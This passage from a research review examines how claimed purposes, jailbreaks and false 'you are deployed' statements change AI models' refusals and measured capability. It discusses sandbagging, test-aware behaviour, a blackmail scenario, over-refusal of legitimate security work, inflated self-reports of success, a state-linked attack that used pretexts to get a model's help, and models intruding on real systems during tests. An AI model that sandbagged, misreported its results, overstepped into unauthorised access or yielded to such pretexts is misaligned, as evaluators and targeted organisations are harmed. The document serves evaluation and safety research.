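| Told that a grader will assess the response | 13.2% | 17.4% |

On average, neither of the first two frames raised compliance, while the "real" and "graded" frames lowered it by about 5 percentage points. The keyword method missed most of that drop, finding a statistically significant effect in only 1 of the 140 combinations of model and frame, compared with 21 for the AI judge. Random variation in the testing software is unlikely to explain the drop, because repeating identical harmless prompts changed the results by only 0.14 points on average.

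The averages hide large differences between models. Nayan and colleagues report that hypothetical wording raised compliance by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B, a model with little safety training. The largest drop under the "real" or "graded" frames was 44.3 points. The paper does not give the wording of the frames or identify which one was hypothetical. By elimination, it was either the academic or the "structured deception" frame, each of which had a mean gain of 0.1 points. A 30-point gain in one model out of 35 would raise the mean by almost 0.9 points, so the same frame must have slightly lowered compliance in the other 34 on average. The gain is evidence about Qwen2-7B's safeguards but weak evidence about the general effect of hypothetical wording.

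The "real" and "graded" frames may have had similar effects because both drew the models' attention to the consequences of a harmful answer, even though one suggests that the request is not a test and the other announces an assessment. The effect of an announced test may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied cases in which the open-weight model Qwen3-32B wrote, while reasoning about a harmful request, that the user might be testing it. The model complied 57.3% of the time when it suspected a test of its abilities, such as following complex instructions, and 25.2% of the time when it suspected a test of its safety.

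These figures are averages over 52 requests to one model and show only a correlation. Whatever made the model suspect a safety test might also have made it refuse. Still, attaching a grader to a harmful request could easily make a model suspect a safety test, which would fit the drop in compliance that Nayan and colleagues found.

A more respectable stated purpose also made little difference to how often models refused to help with scientific misconduct. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) changed the stated goal of 13 requests from misleading other people to improving a document. The refusal rate across eight models went from 44.2% to 41%. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 9.6 points to a rise of 5.8, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Asking the models whether an action was acceptable, instead of asking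 for help with it, raised refusals from 52% to 88%. But this changes the task, and a model that calls misconduct unacceptable may still help with it when asked.

### Claimed purposes in cybersecurity

In computer security, attackers and defenders often need the same information, so whether a model should help can depend heavily on the reason for the request. For *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) built 430 tasks from known software flaws. In each task, the model must explain the flaw, write a proof of concept showing that the flaw is real, and then write an exploit that uses it for an attack. Three security experts rated how much more work it would take to turn each proof of concept into a usable attack. The researchers treated explanations and the less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

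The researchers then tested five models on 50 of the tasks with a claimed purpose added at the start. The user claimed to be doing university coursework, working on the software's own security team, testing a client's system with permission, or running a benchmark. Only the benchmark claim was true. The researchers classified 73 of the requests in these tasks as safe and 77 as risky.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash barely changed their behaviour. DeepSeek could hardly refuse less, since it had refused only 5 of 1,290 requests in the main experiment. GPT-6.1 Sol had refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, so its refusals could have fallen a lot, but none of the four claims changed its behaviour.

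The coursework claim had opposite effects on the other two models. Without a claimed purpose, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 42 of the 77 risky requests. With the coursework claim it refused 16, and its cooperation with safe requests did not change. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all the risky requests whatever the user claimed, but the coursework claim reduced the number of safe requests it complied with from 39 of 73 to 27. The other claims had smaller effects in the same directions. Saebo and colleagues ran each condition once, so chance could explain the smallest changes, which were two or three requests, but it is less likely to explain the coursework results.

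This part of the study measured whether models complied with requests, not whether their responses worked. Some of GPT-5.6 Terra's 26 additional responses to risky requests probably contained working attacks, since the model succeeded on 41.4% of the risky tasks with automatic checks in the main experiment, even with refusals counted as failures. But the study did not compare the model's success rate on the same attempted tasks with and without the coursework claim, so the result is evidence about the safeguard and not about hidden skill.

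Claiming permission can also make models more likely to refuse. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which used requests from legitimate security work, models refused 21.8% of requests that contained a claim of authorisation. When the researchers removed the claim from refused prompts, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may treat such claims as signs of an attempted jailbreak. Some of the fall might have come from asking again, because a model that refuses a borderline request once may accept it the next time.

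Adding a professional role or a statement of permission to every prompt could lower a model's score. Comparing the framed prompt with a plain one would reveal this, but many tests use only one wording.

### Refusals that the model did not make

In the main CyberDualEval experiment, provider filters, not the models themselves, produced 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals (99.5%) recorded for the seven closed models. This count includes filters that switched the user to a different model. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), another study of cybersecurity requests, reports provider blocks separately from refusals written by the model.

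The 99.5% figure does not include the experiment with claimed purposes. But in a related test, GPT-5.6 Terra received the same 50 tasks with no claimed purpose, and filters produced 43 of its 44 refusals. When the coursework claim removed 26 refusals of risky requests, it must have done so mostly by triggering the filter less often. The claim may have affected the filter directly, or it may have changed what the model wrote so that less of it triggered the filter. Either way, it would be misleading to say that the claim persuaded the model to cooperate.

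A developer can usually test a model without its filter, but outside evaluators may not be able to, so a filter can make a model appear less capable to them than it is. In CyberDualEval, five of the seven closed models refused every risky request and so succeeded on none. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted, compared with 60.3% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The older model still did better on risky tasks because it attempted some of them.

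Models can also work on a task before refusing it. Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, before a refusal ended its work. Saebo and colleagues saved and tested the files that models had produced before refusing. In 12 cases across Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the files contained a working proof of concept or exploit. An evaluator who marks every refusal as a failure and discards the files would miss these successes.

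Evaluators can also mistake a service failure for a refusal. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target*, Erdem (2026) had four models each make 100 attempts to break into a server that he had deliberately made insecure. An early draft gave Claude Sonnet 4 a refusal rate of 42%, but Erdem withdrew that figure after finding that every supposed refusal was a message that Anthropic's servers were overloaded.

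His software had recorded almost any failed call to Anthropic's service as a refusal. This happened 91 times, across 42 of the 100 runs. The error messages arrived after about half a second, while real responses usually took two to five seconds. In one run, the model carried out four steps of the attack without objection before an error interrupted the fifth, although its instructions had not changed.

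The mistake also lowered the apparent success rate, because the software ended a run if it recorded a refusal after the first two steps. Claude Sonnet 4 compromised all three services on the server in 61 of its 100 runs. But all 39 unsuccessful runs contained overload errors, and the model succeeded in all 58 runs without them. Someone who believed the original refusal figure might have tried a more persuasive frame, rerun the test when there were no overload errors, and credited the frame with a gain of almost 40 points.

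After the correction, Erdem found no lasting refusals by any model in the 400 runs. All the prompts described the work as an authorised penetration test, and the software repeated this if a model refused in the first two steps. The description was true, because Erdem owned the server. He did not run a comparison without the claim of permission, so the experiment cannot show whether it had any effect.

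### Whether disguised requests get worse answers

When a frame gets a model to attempt more tasks, the extra answers are useful only if they are good enough. Researchers can study this in an extreme form with jailbreaks, many of which disguise the question in complicated ways. Souly and colleagues had already found that jailbreaks can make answers worse, but answers to harmful questions are hard to grade.

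In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by getting models to refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained some models to refuse mathematics or biology questions. For others, they reworded school arithmetic to mention dangerous objects, such as bombs, which triggered the models' existing refusals. Because the odd wording could itself have made the sums harder, they also wrote a version about things like unicorns and kept only the questions that the model could still answer in that form.

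They then applied eight jailbreaks and measured accuracy on the questions that the model answered. In the notation used above, they defined the loss as

L = (s₀ − s₁)/s₀,

where s₀ is the accuracy of the original model without the added refusals, and s₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, for example, the loss is 50%.

The largest loss was 92%, on mathematics. Other jailbreaks got past the refusals just as well with hardly any loss. Nikolić and colleagues found that the most damaging ones substantially changed the instructions. The small losses under the best jailbreaks show that the added refusal training had hidden the models' mathematical ability without removing much of it. In that sense a jailbreak can recover hidden ability, but only ability the same model already showed when asked plainly before the training.

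These experiments used models from 2024, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The losses are smaller in newer and stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the models, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

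Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over all the questions, so any remaining refusals would count toward the loss in accuracy. But they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak on each set of questions. Their figures therefore apply to a persistent user, and someone who tried only one prompt might get worse answers.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the question, and weaker models often failed because they could not decode it. Role-play and other disguises in ordinary language reduced accuracy much less, by under 10% in every model stronger than Haiku 4.5 in the examples that Zhu and colleagues plotted. Longer disguises generally reduced accuracy more, even among those that did not encode the question. A claimed purpose of a few sentences, like those in CyberDualEval, should therefore make a strong model's answers only slightly worse, although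 Saebo and colleagues did not measure this.

A disguise can raise the total score even if it makes the answers worse. Suppose the model attempts every task when the prompt is disguised, and the tasks it refuses under the plain prompt are no harder than the others. The disguised score is then (1 − L) × s₀, and the plain score is a × s₀, where a is the share of tasks the model attempts with the plain prompt. The disguise raises the score whenever a is below 1 − L. This threshold is 67% with the average loss for Haiku 4.5 and 92% with the loss for Opus 4.6.

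The loss also varied with the type of task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on biology questions that mostly require recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated disguise may use up some of the model's limited capacity to reason, leaving less for the question, but they did not test this explanation. They used only five sets of questions, so other differences between the sets could also be responsible.

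They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers much worse when arguing that a frontier model is safe. The small losses on exam questions support that advice. Losses may be larger on longer tasks that require a model to act, since an early mistake can spoil later steps. In a preliminary experiment on such tasks, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average, even though its developer had trained that version not to refuse. If an evaluator has to disguise a long hacking task to get a model to attempt it, a low score may reflect the disguise as much as the model's ability.

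## Experiments that mislead a model about being tested

A sandbagging model deliberately underperforms but may still attempt every task, so its results can look like those of a weaker model. If it underperforms because it recognises a test, falsely telling it that it is serving real users might restore its full performance. Experiments that check whether this pretext works can help evaluators decide whether they need to lie to the models they test.

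### Models with a known hidden ability

An evaluator who raises a model's score from 40% to 55% can't tell whether those 15 points are everything the model was holding back or only a third of it. To measure how well a method recovers hidden ability, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know. They therefore build model organisms, which are models with a deliberately added fault, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease. The share of hidden ability that a method recovers is

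R = (A₁ − A₀)/(A − A₀),

where A is the model's accuracy when it hides nothing, A₀ is its accuracy while hiding, and A₁ is its accuracy after the evaluator has applied the method. If the method achieves nothing, R is 0, and if it recovers everything, R is 1. Nobody knows A for an ordinary model that might be sandbagging, so nobody can calculate R for it.

Researchers can make a model hide an ability by instructing or training it to underperform. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues did both in *AI Sandbagging* (2024). They got leading models of the time to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless tests. This showed that models can produce misleadingly low scores, but not that any model does so without being instructed or trained to.

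In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. The models imitated good answers when given the password and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. For example, without the password, a coding model with seven billion parameters wrote programs like those of a model with one billion. Researchers who know the password can measure the ability directly and then check how close an elicitation method gets to it without the password.

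### Telling a model that it is deployed

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tested a false deployment statement on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The model normally answered 58.6% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 15.6% when the researchers told it in the system prompt that it was being evaluated on dangerous knowledge, that it would be shut down if it showed too much competence, and that it should get as many answers wrong as possible.

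Next, they kept that system prompt and added a few sentences to the user's message: "Actually, you are being deployed right now. You are not in an evaluation." They also told the model not to worry about being shut down. This recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, which corresponds to a score of about 51%.

The effect is large, but the added sentences may have worked by cancelling the system prompt's reason to underperform. An honest sentence, such as "Ignore the instruction to underperform", might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test one. The model also scored higher with the original, honest prompt (58.6%) than with the added sentences. The result is therefore not evidence that a lie can reveal ability that honest prompts miss.

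Nguyen and colleagues also tried to change the model's internal representation of being tested. They found a direction in its activity that separated test-like text from ordinary requests, and pushed the activity along that direction while the model answered. This technique, called steering, recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with individual features, which are internal patterns that another tool had labelled by topic, recovered at most 25%. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so some of the recovery may have come from simply disturbing the model.

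The researchers suspect that Llama does not use its representation of being tested when it underperforms on these questions. If they are right, the deployment statement probably acted as a new instruction rather than as information about the model's situation. But the steering may instead have been too crude to change what the model represented.

They also doubt that the statement would work as well in realistic cases. Telling a model unprompted that a conversation is not a test may make the conversation look more artificial, and a capable model that was sandbagging strategically could recognise the statement and disregard it.

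### Whether models believe the statement

Models often keep classifying a conversation as a test after being told otherwise. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told several models in a system prompt that they were deployed, gave them a programming question and a paragraph of context, and then asked whether the interaction was an evaluation. The probability of a yes ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the model and the style of the paragraph.

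Overall, the statement lowered the probabilities somewhat compared with the other system prompts. An empty system prompt produced similar or higher probabilities, so a model does not assume it is talking to a real user just because the prompt doesn't mention testing.

Half of the paragraphs imitated AI researchers, with technical vocabulary and citations, and the other half imitated ordinary users. The researchers' style also raised the probability of an "evaluation" answer, by 13 to 27 percentage points. Evaluators tend to write like researchers, so they may undermine their own pretext.

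Models that reason at length were harder to convince that they weren't being tested. Baek and colleagues gave reasoning and non-reasoning versions of three models a system prompt saying that the model was helping a real user. The reasoning versions classified more of the conversations as evaluations, by 9.3 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 30.8 for Qwen3-80B. In their written reasoning, they cited details such as an unusually well-structured specification, which the non-reasoning versions explained away as plausible in real life.

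These figures probably overstate how often models suspect a test unprompted. Nguyen and colleagues point out that asking a model whether it is being tested hints that it is. A model's stated suspicion also may not affect its answers. Llama recovered most of its accuracy after the deployment statement, but nobody measured whether it believed the statement.

Baek and colleagues also propose that models behave differently under observation because of sycophancy, meaning that they do what they think the researchers want to see. Another explanation is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims to avoid being retrained or shut down. As evidence for sycophancy, they compared responses a model wrote when told that its conversations could be used for training with those it wrote when told that they would stay private. Features related to ratings were active in 13.7% of responses on average in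 the first condition and 8.6% in the second. Features related to getting caught differed less, at 18.2% and 16.4%. The researchers say that their results do not rule out scheming.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If a model scores low to avoid the consequences of a high score, convincing it that nobody is testing it might improve its performance. If it scores low to please researchers, honestly telling it that they want its best work might be enough. Nguyen and colleagues gave the model both motives by using a system prompt that combined a shutdown threat with a request for wrong answers.

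### When a model treats the test as a puzzle

Recognizing that a scenario is staged may not make a model behave better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2026) studied Gemini in three kinds of scenario that tempt a model to act unethically. In one, Gemini had 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, with feedback that was wrong 30% of the time, and could cheat by opening the file that contained the number. In another, Gemini could blackmail an executive who was about to delete it.

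In runs where its reasoning clearly described the scenario as contrived, Gemini acted unethically almost as often as it did overall. But it behaved better than average when its reasoning mentioned a trap or a safety test, and worse when it mentioned a puzzle or a simulation. In some of the puzzle or simulation runs, it compared the scenario to a hacking competition, where breaking the rules is the point.

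This is a correlation, and a model might describe the task as a puzzle because it was already going to cheat. Still, Google DeepMind concludes that such tests often fail to give even a one-sided bound on a model's misbehavior in real use. A model might behave better or worse in the test than in real use.

The team studied conduct, but the same uncertainty affects tests of capability. A model may try harder at a hacking task if it believes the task is a competition than if it believes it is attacking a real company. In the refusal experiments described earlier, models complied less on average when told that the situation was real. Falsely telling a model that it is deployed could therefore stop it from sandbagging but also make it refuse more.

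Telling a model that a hacking target is real can make it try harder on the tasks it attempts but attempt fewer of them, and these effects can cancel out. Suppose a model that is holding back attempts 90% of the tasks and solves 40% of those it attempts. Its score is 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. If it is told that the target is real, it stops holding back and solves 70% of the tasks it attempts, but it attempts only 50% of them. Its score is then 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. An evaluator who looked only at the total scores would conclude that the statement had almost no effect.

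Because the direction of the error is unknown, it makes sense to run the test with and without the statement and keep the higher result for each task. A correct solution under either wording is evidence of capability, if the statement doesn't hint at the answer and the evaluator accounts for the extra attempt.

### Prompting compared with further training

Evaluators can also try to recover hidden ability by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, usually on examples of correct answers. This method does not depend on what the model believes about its situation.

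*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared the two approaches on models that hid an ability behind a password. Some were ordinary password-locked models, and others were also trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal processing behind good answers and makes the hidden ability harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompts recovered the ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken model, possibly because a prompt has to overcome the suppression only once to produce a single-letter answer, whereas a working program requires many correct steps in a row.

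Greenblatt and colleagues had found that for tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required several hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program. Training on examples from one subject usually recovered ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

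The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, no amount of them restored full performance. This is a problem for evaluators who want to measure an ability that no available person or model can demonstrate well.

Evaluators who lack good examples but can check answers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded on its own. One of their models imitated such a weak mathematician that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward, and training recovered much less of its ability.

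Later results are less favourable to fine-tuning. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, instructed four open-weight models to underperform on MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exam questions used in many of the role experiments. They then tried several ways to recover the lost accuracy. The table shows results for a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, averaged over five runs, and for two methods that change only the model's input.

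| Model | Told to underperform | Five solved examples in the prompt | Opening of the answer already written | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 30.8% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 67.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 42.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 27.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning did best on three of the models, often by a wide margin, but both of the other methods beat it on Qwen3-32B. Training all of that model's weights raised the average to 63.6%, still below the result with five solved examples, and the runs varied widely.

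Prompting also worked better than lightweight fine-tuning on two password-locked versions of Mistral. Five solved examples in the prompt brought their accuracy to 57.8% and 51.4%, while fine-tuning reached only 39.2% and 21.5%. The number of training examples may partly explain the apparent conflict with fine-tuning's earlier success. Niyigaba and colleagues describe budgets as small as four and sixteen examples, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed several hundred for multiple-choice questions.

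### Finding sandbaggers without knowing the answer

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, the evaluators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) didn't know which models were hiding something. A red team at UK AISI and partner organisations prepared three benign models and two sandbaggers, code-named Cedar and Oak. A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers.

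Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task by imitating Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than the one the red team built it from. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to make harmless models look suspicious.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models, and it classified one of the five correctly. It relied mainly on prompts, including solved examples and 16 other system prompts, some of which contained Bible verses or instructions to underperform. The team expected some of these prompts to raise a sandbagger's score sharply but leave a benign model's unchanged. But benign models' scores rose too, and Cedar gained less than some of them. The team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

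Prompts did help with Oak, raising its score on the hacking challenges by 8 percentage points. The blue team correctly flagged Oak, but had also flagged all three benign models. One of these was a copy of the small model that the team was using as a trusted reference, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it mistook the copy's ordinary weakness for deception.

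In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct solution to a task recovered all of its hidden ability on that kind of task. The team now identified Cedar and cleared one benign model, but it lowered its estimate for Oak and classified two of the five models correctly overall. It had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

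Training recovered the ability of both sandbaggers, but it did not reliably distinguish them from benign models. One benign model gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training on a single solution, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Training also raised Oak's score by more than the 13 points its password did, so the gain was larger than the amount Oak had been hiding.

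These false positives matter if the aim is to accuse a model of sandbagging, but less if it is to measure capability. A benign model that gains 10 points from training on one example could evidently do better than its first score, unless the training gave away the answer. For example, scores at noughts and crosses rose to almost 100% for most of the models, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in its one example.

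The two passwords also show that what unlocks a hidden ability may have little to do with anything a person would think to say. Cedar's was a string of meaningless symbols. Oak's was the indentation of the text describing its tools, with four spaces hiding its ability and two revealing it. Neither has any particular connection to a role, a story or a claim about deployment. Training recovered the ability without the password, but mainly when the example came from the task on which the model was underperforming. Training models not to refuse recovered nothing, and training on other tasks did not help with a model like Oak that underperformed selectively.

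### Scores below chance

A model that deliberately avoids correct answers can score lower than one that guesses. Clinical psychologists use the same idea to identify people who fake memory loss. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of two-choice questions right by guessing, so a much lower score suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them.

Gan and colleagues give a general version for multiple-choice tests. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of questions whose correct answer is the first option, the second option and so on, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of the model's answers that fall on each option. If the model's choices are unrelated to the correct answers, its expected accuracy is

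p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … ,

which is a weighted average of the p's. It cannot be lower than the smallest of them, whatever the model's favourite letter. In their test, the smallest share was 23.7%, for option D.

Two leading models fell far below this floor when Gan and colleagues asked them to hit a reduced score. Claude Opus 5 stayed at 98% when asked to perform at 60% of its ability but dropped to 1.2% when asked for 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to 1.2% when asked for 30%. A score of 1.2% is three correct answers out of 250, while a model that always chose D would get about 59. Claude's score of 22.4% when asked for 40% was also below the floor, but chance could easily explain a shortfall that small.

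Llama's 15.6% in the deployment experiment appears to be another case. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25% if the correct answers are spread roughly evenly. With 1,000 questions, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) found that three smaller models did not score below chance when told to "deliberately underperform". The models, which had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10%, and the lowest accuracy for any model in any subject was 15.6%.

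Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction to underperform. But when asked to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%, so both could avoid correct answers when told exactly how. They seem not to have interpreted "underperform" as "find the right answer and choose another".

Llama-3-8B followed the instruction to do badly by favouring options in the middle of the list. It chose option E 31.8% of the time, up from about 11%. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by almost 33 percentage points. A model that always chose E would be right about one time in ten, so favouring E moves the overall score towards chance but not below it.

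The original test always listed the options in the same order, so wrong answers in the middle of the list might just have been unusually tempting. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options on 2,000 questions. Llama's share of E answers barely changed, from 51.2% to 49.9%. It answered 72.1% of questions correctly when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. The model gave the same letter before and after rotation on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% Cacioli had set in advance as confirmation of a purely positional rule, so the content still influenced individual answers.

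An uneven spread of answer letters might therefore reveal some underperformance that a below-chance test would miss. Gan and colleagues found an extreme case after training Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a weaker model. When they exaggerated the effect of this training, up to 97% of the model's new errors fell on option D, while none of the natural models they compared it with put more than 30% of its answers on one letter. This sign is easy to remove, however. When they corrected for the model's average preference, the share of D answers fell from 70% to 13%, but much of the drop in accuracy remained.

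Passing either check does not prove that a model is honest. GPT-5.6 would have passed both in the beginner role described earlier, and a model like Cedar that copies a real weaker model's mistakes probably would too. A score far below chance also does not show why a model avoided the right answers; Claude, Gemini and Llama did so because someone asked them to.

### Models that underperform unprompted

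Models built to hide an ability are more useful for showing that a testing method is weak than for showing that it is strong. The prompts that failed on Cedar missed an ability that was certainly there, so if the same prompts find nothing in an ordinary model, that is little reassurance that the ability is absent. A method that succeeds on a built model has overcome one particular way of hiding an ability, and others may be harder to overcome.

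Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, while an ordinary model's hidden ability might depend on context in much more complicated ways. The researchers trained their models to imitate strong answers whenever the password was present, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to unlock. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. The researchers also consider their models a poor test of prompting methods, because they made no special effort to protect them against jailbreaks.

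Unprompted sandbagging could also be easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it and left no written plan. A model that decided on its own to underperform might write down its reasons. But it might also notice and resist attempts to recover its ability, which a password-locked model has no reason to do.

Neither a model instructed to underperform nor a password-locked model is a good test of the effect of falsely telling a model that it is deployed. With the first, the false statement may simply cancel the instruction to underperform. The second responds to its password, so whether it represents the situation as a test may make no difference.

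A better test would use a model that underperforms whenever it infers from realistic cues that it is being tested, without a password or instruction in the prompt. Baek and colleagues trained models on invented documents that linked evaluations with type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, so that a model's code would indicate whether it suspected a test. Researchers could try similar training to make a model's accuracy drop when it suspects a test. They could then compare how much ability the model recovers when they falsely tell it that it is deployed and when they honestly ask for its best work.

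## What released models and real evaluations have shown

Outside the laboratory, evidence that context changes what a model does comes from product decisions, attacks and accidents. These cases can show that an effect exists but rarely how large it is, because several things usually change at once and nobody runs the same tasks without those changes.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. The two are the same trained model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 scores far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests such as exploit development. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because its filters detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to the older model.

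Anthropic's apps tell the user when this substitution happens. But the original version of the system card also described a safeguard that users would not see. It covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's list of methods, which included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and fine-tuning a small number of weights. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement listed three visible safeguards but left this one out.

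Filters usually lower the attempt rate a, but this safeguard would have lowered the success rate s, because the model would have kept answering. Suppose an outside evaluator had given 100 tasks about training large models to Fable 5, and it had attempted them all and solved 30. The evaluator could not have told whether the failures came from a lack of skill or from the safeguard. If presenting the tasks as a student's exercise had then raised the score to 50, the role would have seemed to make the model more skilled, even if the new wording had only avoided the safeguard. The share of traffic affected was low, but a test of AI research ability may consist largely of the requests that the safeguard targeted.

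Critics feared that the secrecy would hinder academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Others felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or admit that it won't (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic changed course within two days, announcing that it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give developers who connect to the model directly a reason for each block. The company told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).

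Anthropic also explained why it had chosen hidden safeguards, in a post reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It argued that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms, which helps ordinary users, but hiding it makes the model harder to measure. If the safeguard is visible, evaluators can at least count blocked requests separately from failed attempts.

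### A false pretext in a real attack

In September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

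The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part. But the attackers also used software that split the operation into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate by itself. A model given only one such job might do it without any story about who is asking. The report doesn't compare the same jobs with and without the claim, so it doesn't show how much the pretext contributed.

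It also doesn't give the number of requests that Claude refused. If the attackers tried many stories and kept the one that worked, that story would look more effective than it was. In the controlled experiments on cybersecurity requests, a claimed purpose lowered refusals, raised them or had no effect, depending on the model. The attack is consistent with all of those results, since attackers need only one model and one story that work.

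The case shows that serious attackers lie to models about their purpose, and that a model can give them substantial help when they do. Evaluators who only ask openly for help with an attack and record a refusal would therefore miss a realistic form of misuse. But the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation, a limit on the deception that tests of single requests would also miss.

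Claude also reported successes it had not achieved, claiming to have found passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic attributes this to hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently. There is no evidence that the pretext caused it. But an evaluator who relied on the model's own reports would overestimate s, so both framed and unframed attempts need an independent check of what the model achieved.

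### Tests that were more real than the model was told

Evaluators have also given models false context by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

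We can't tell from these cases whether the false statement caused the intrusions, because there was no comparison group of models with accurate instructions. A causal link is plausible, since a model that believes it is attacking a simulation has less reason to hold back. But all four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may also share other features that made an intrusion more likely. Nor can we estimate the size of the effect from the number of cases. Anthropic found the four in a search of about 481 million transcripts, but only 9.2 million of those showed even preliminary signs of internet access, and many of the tests had nothing to do with hacking.

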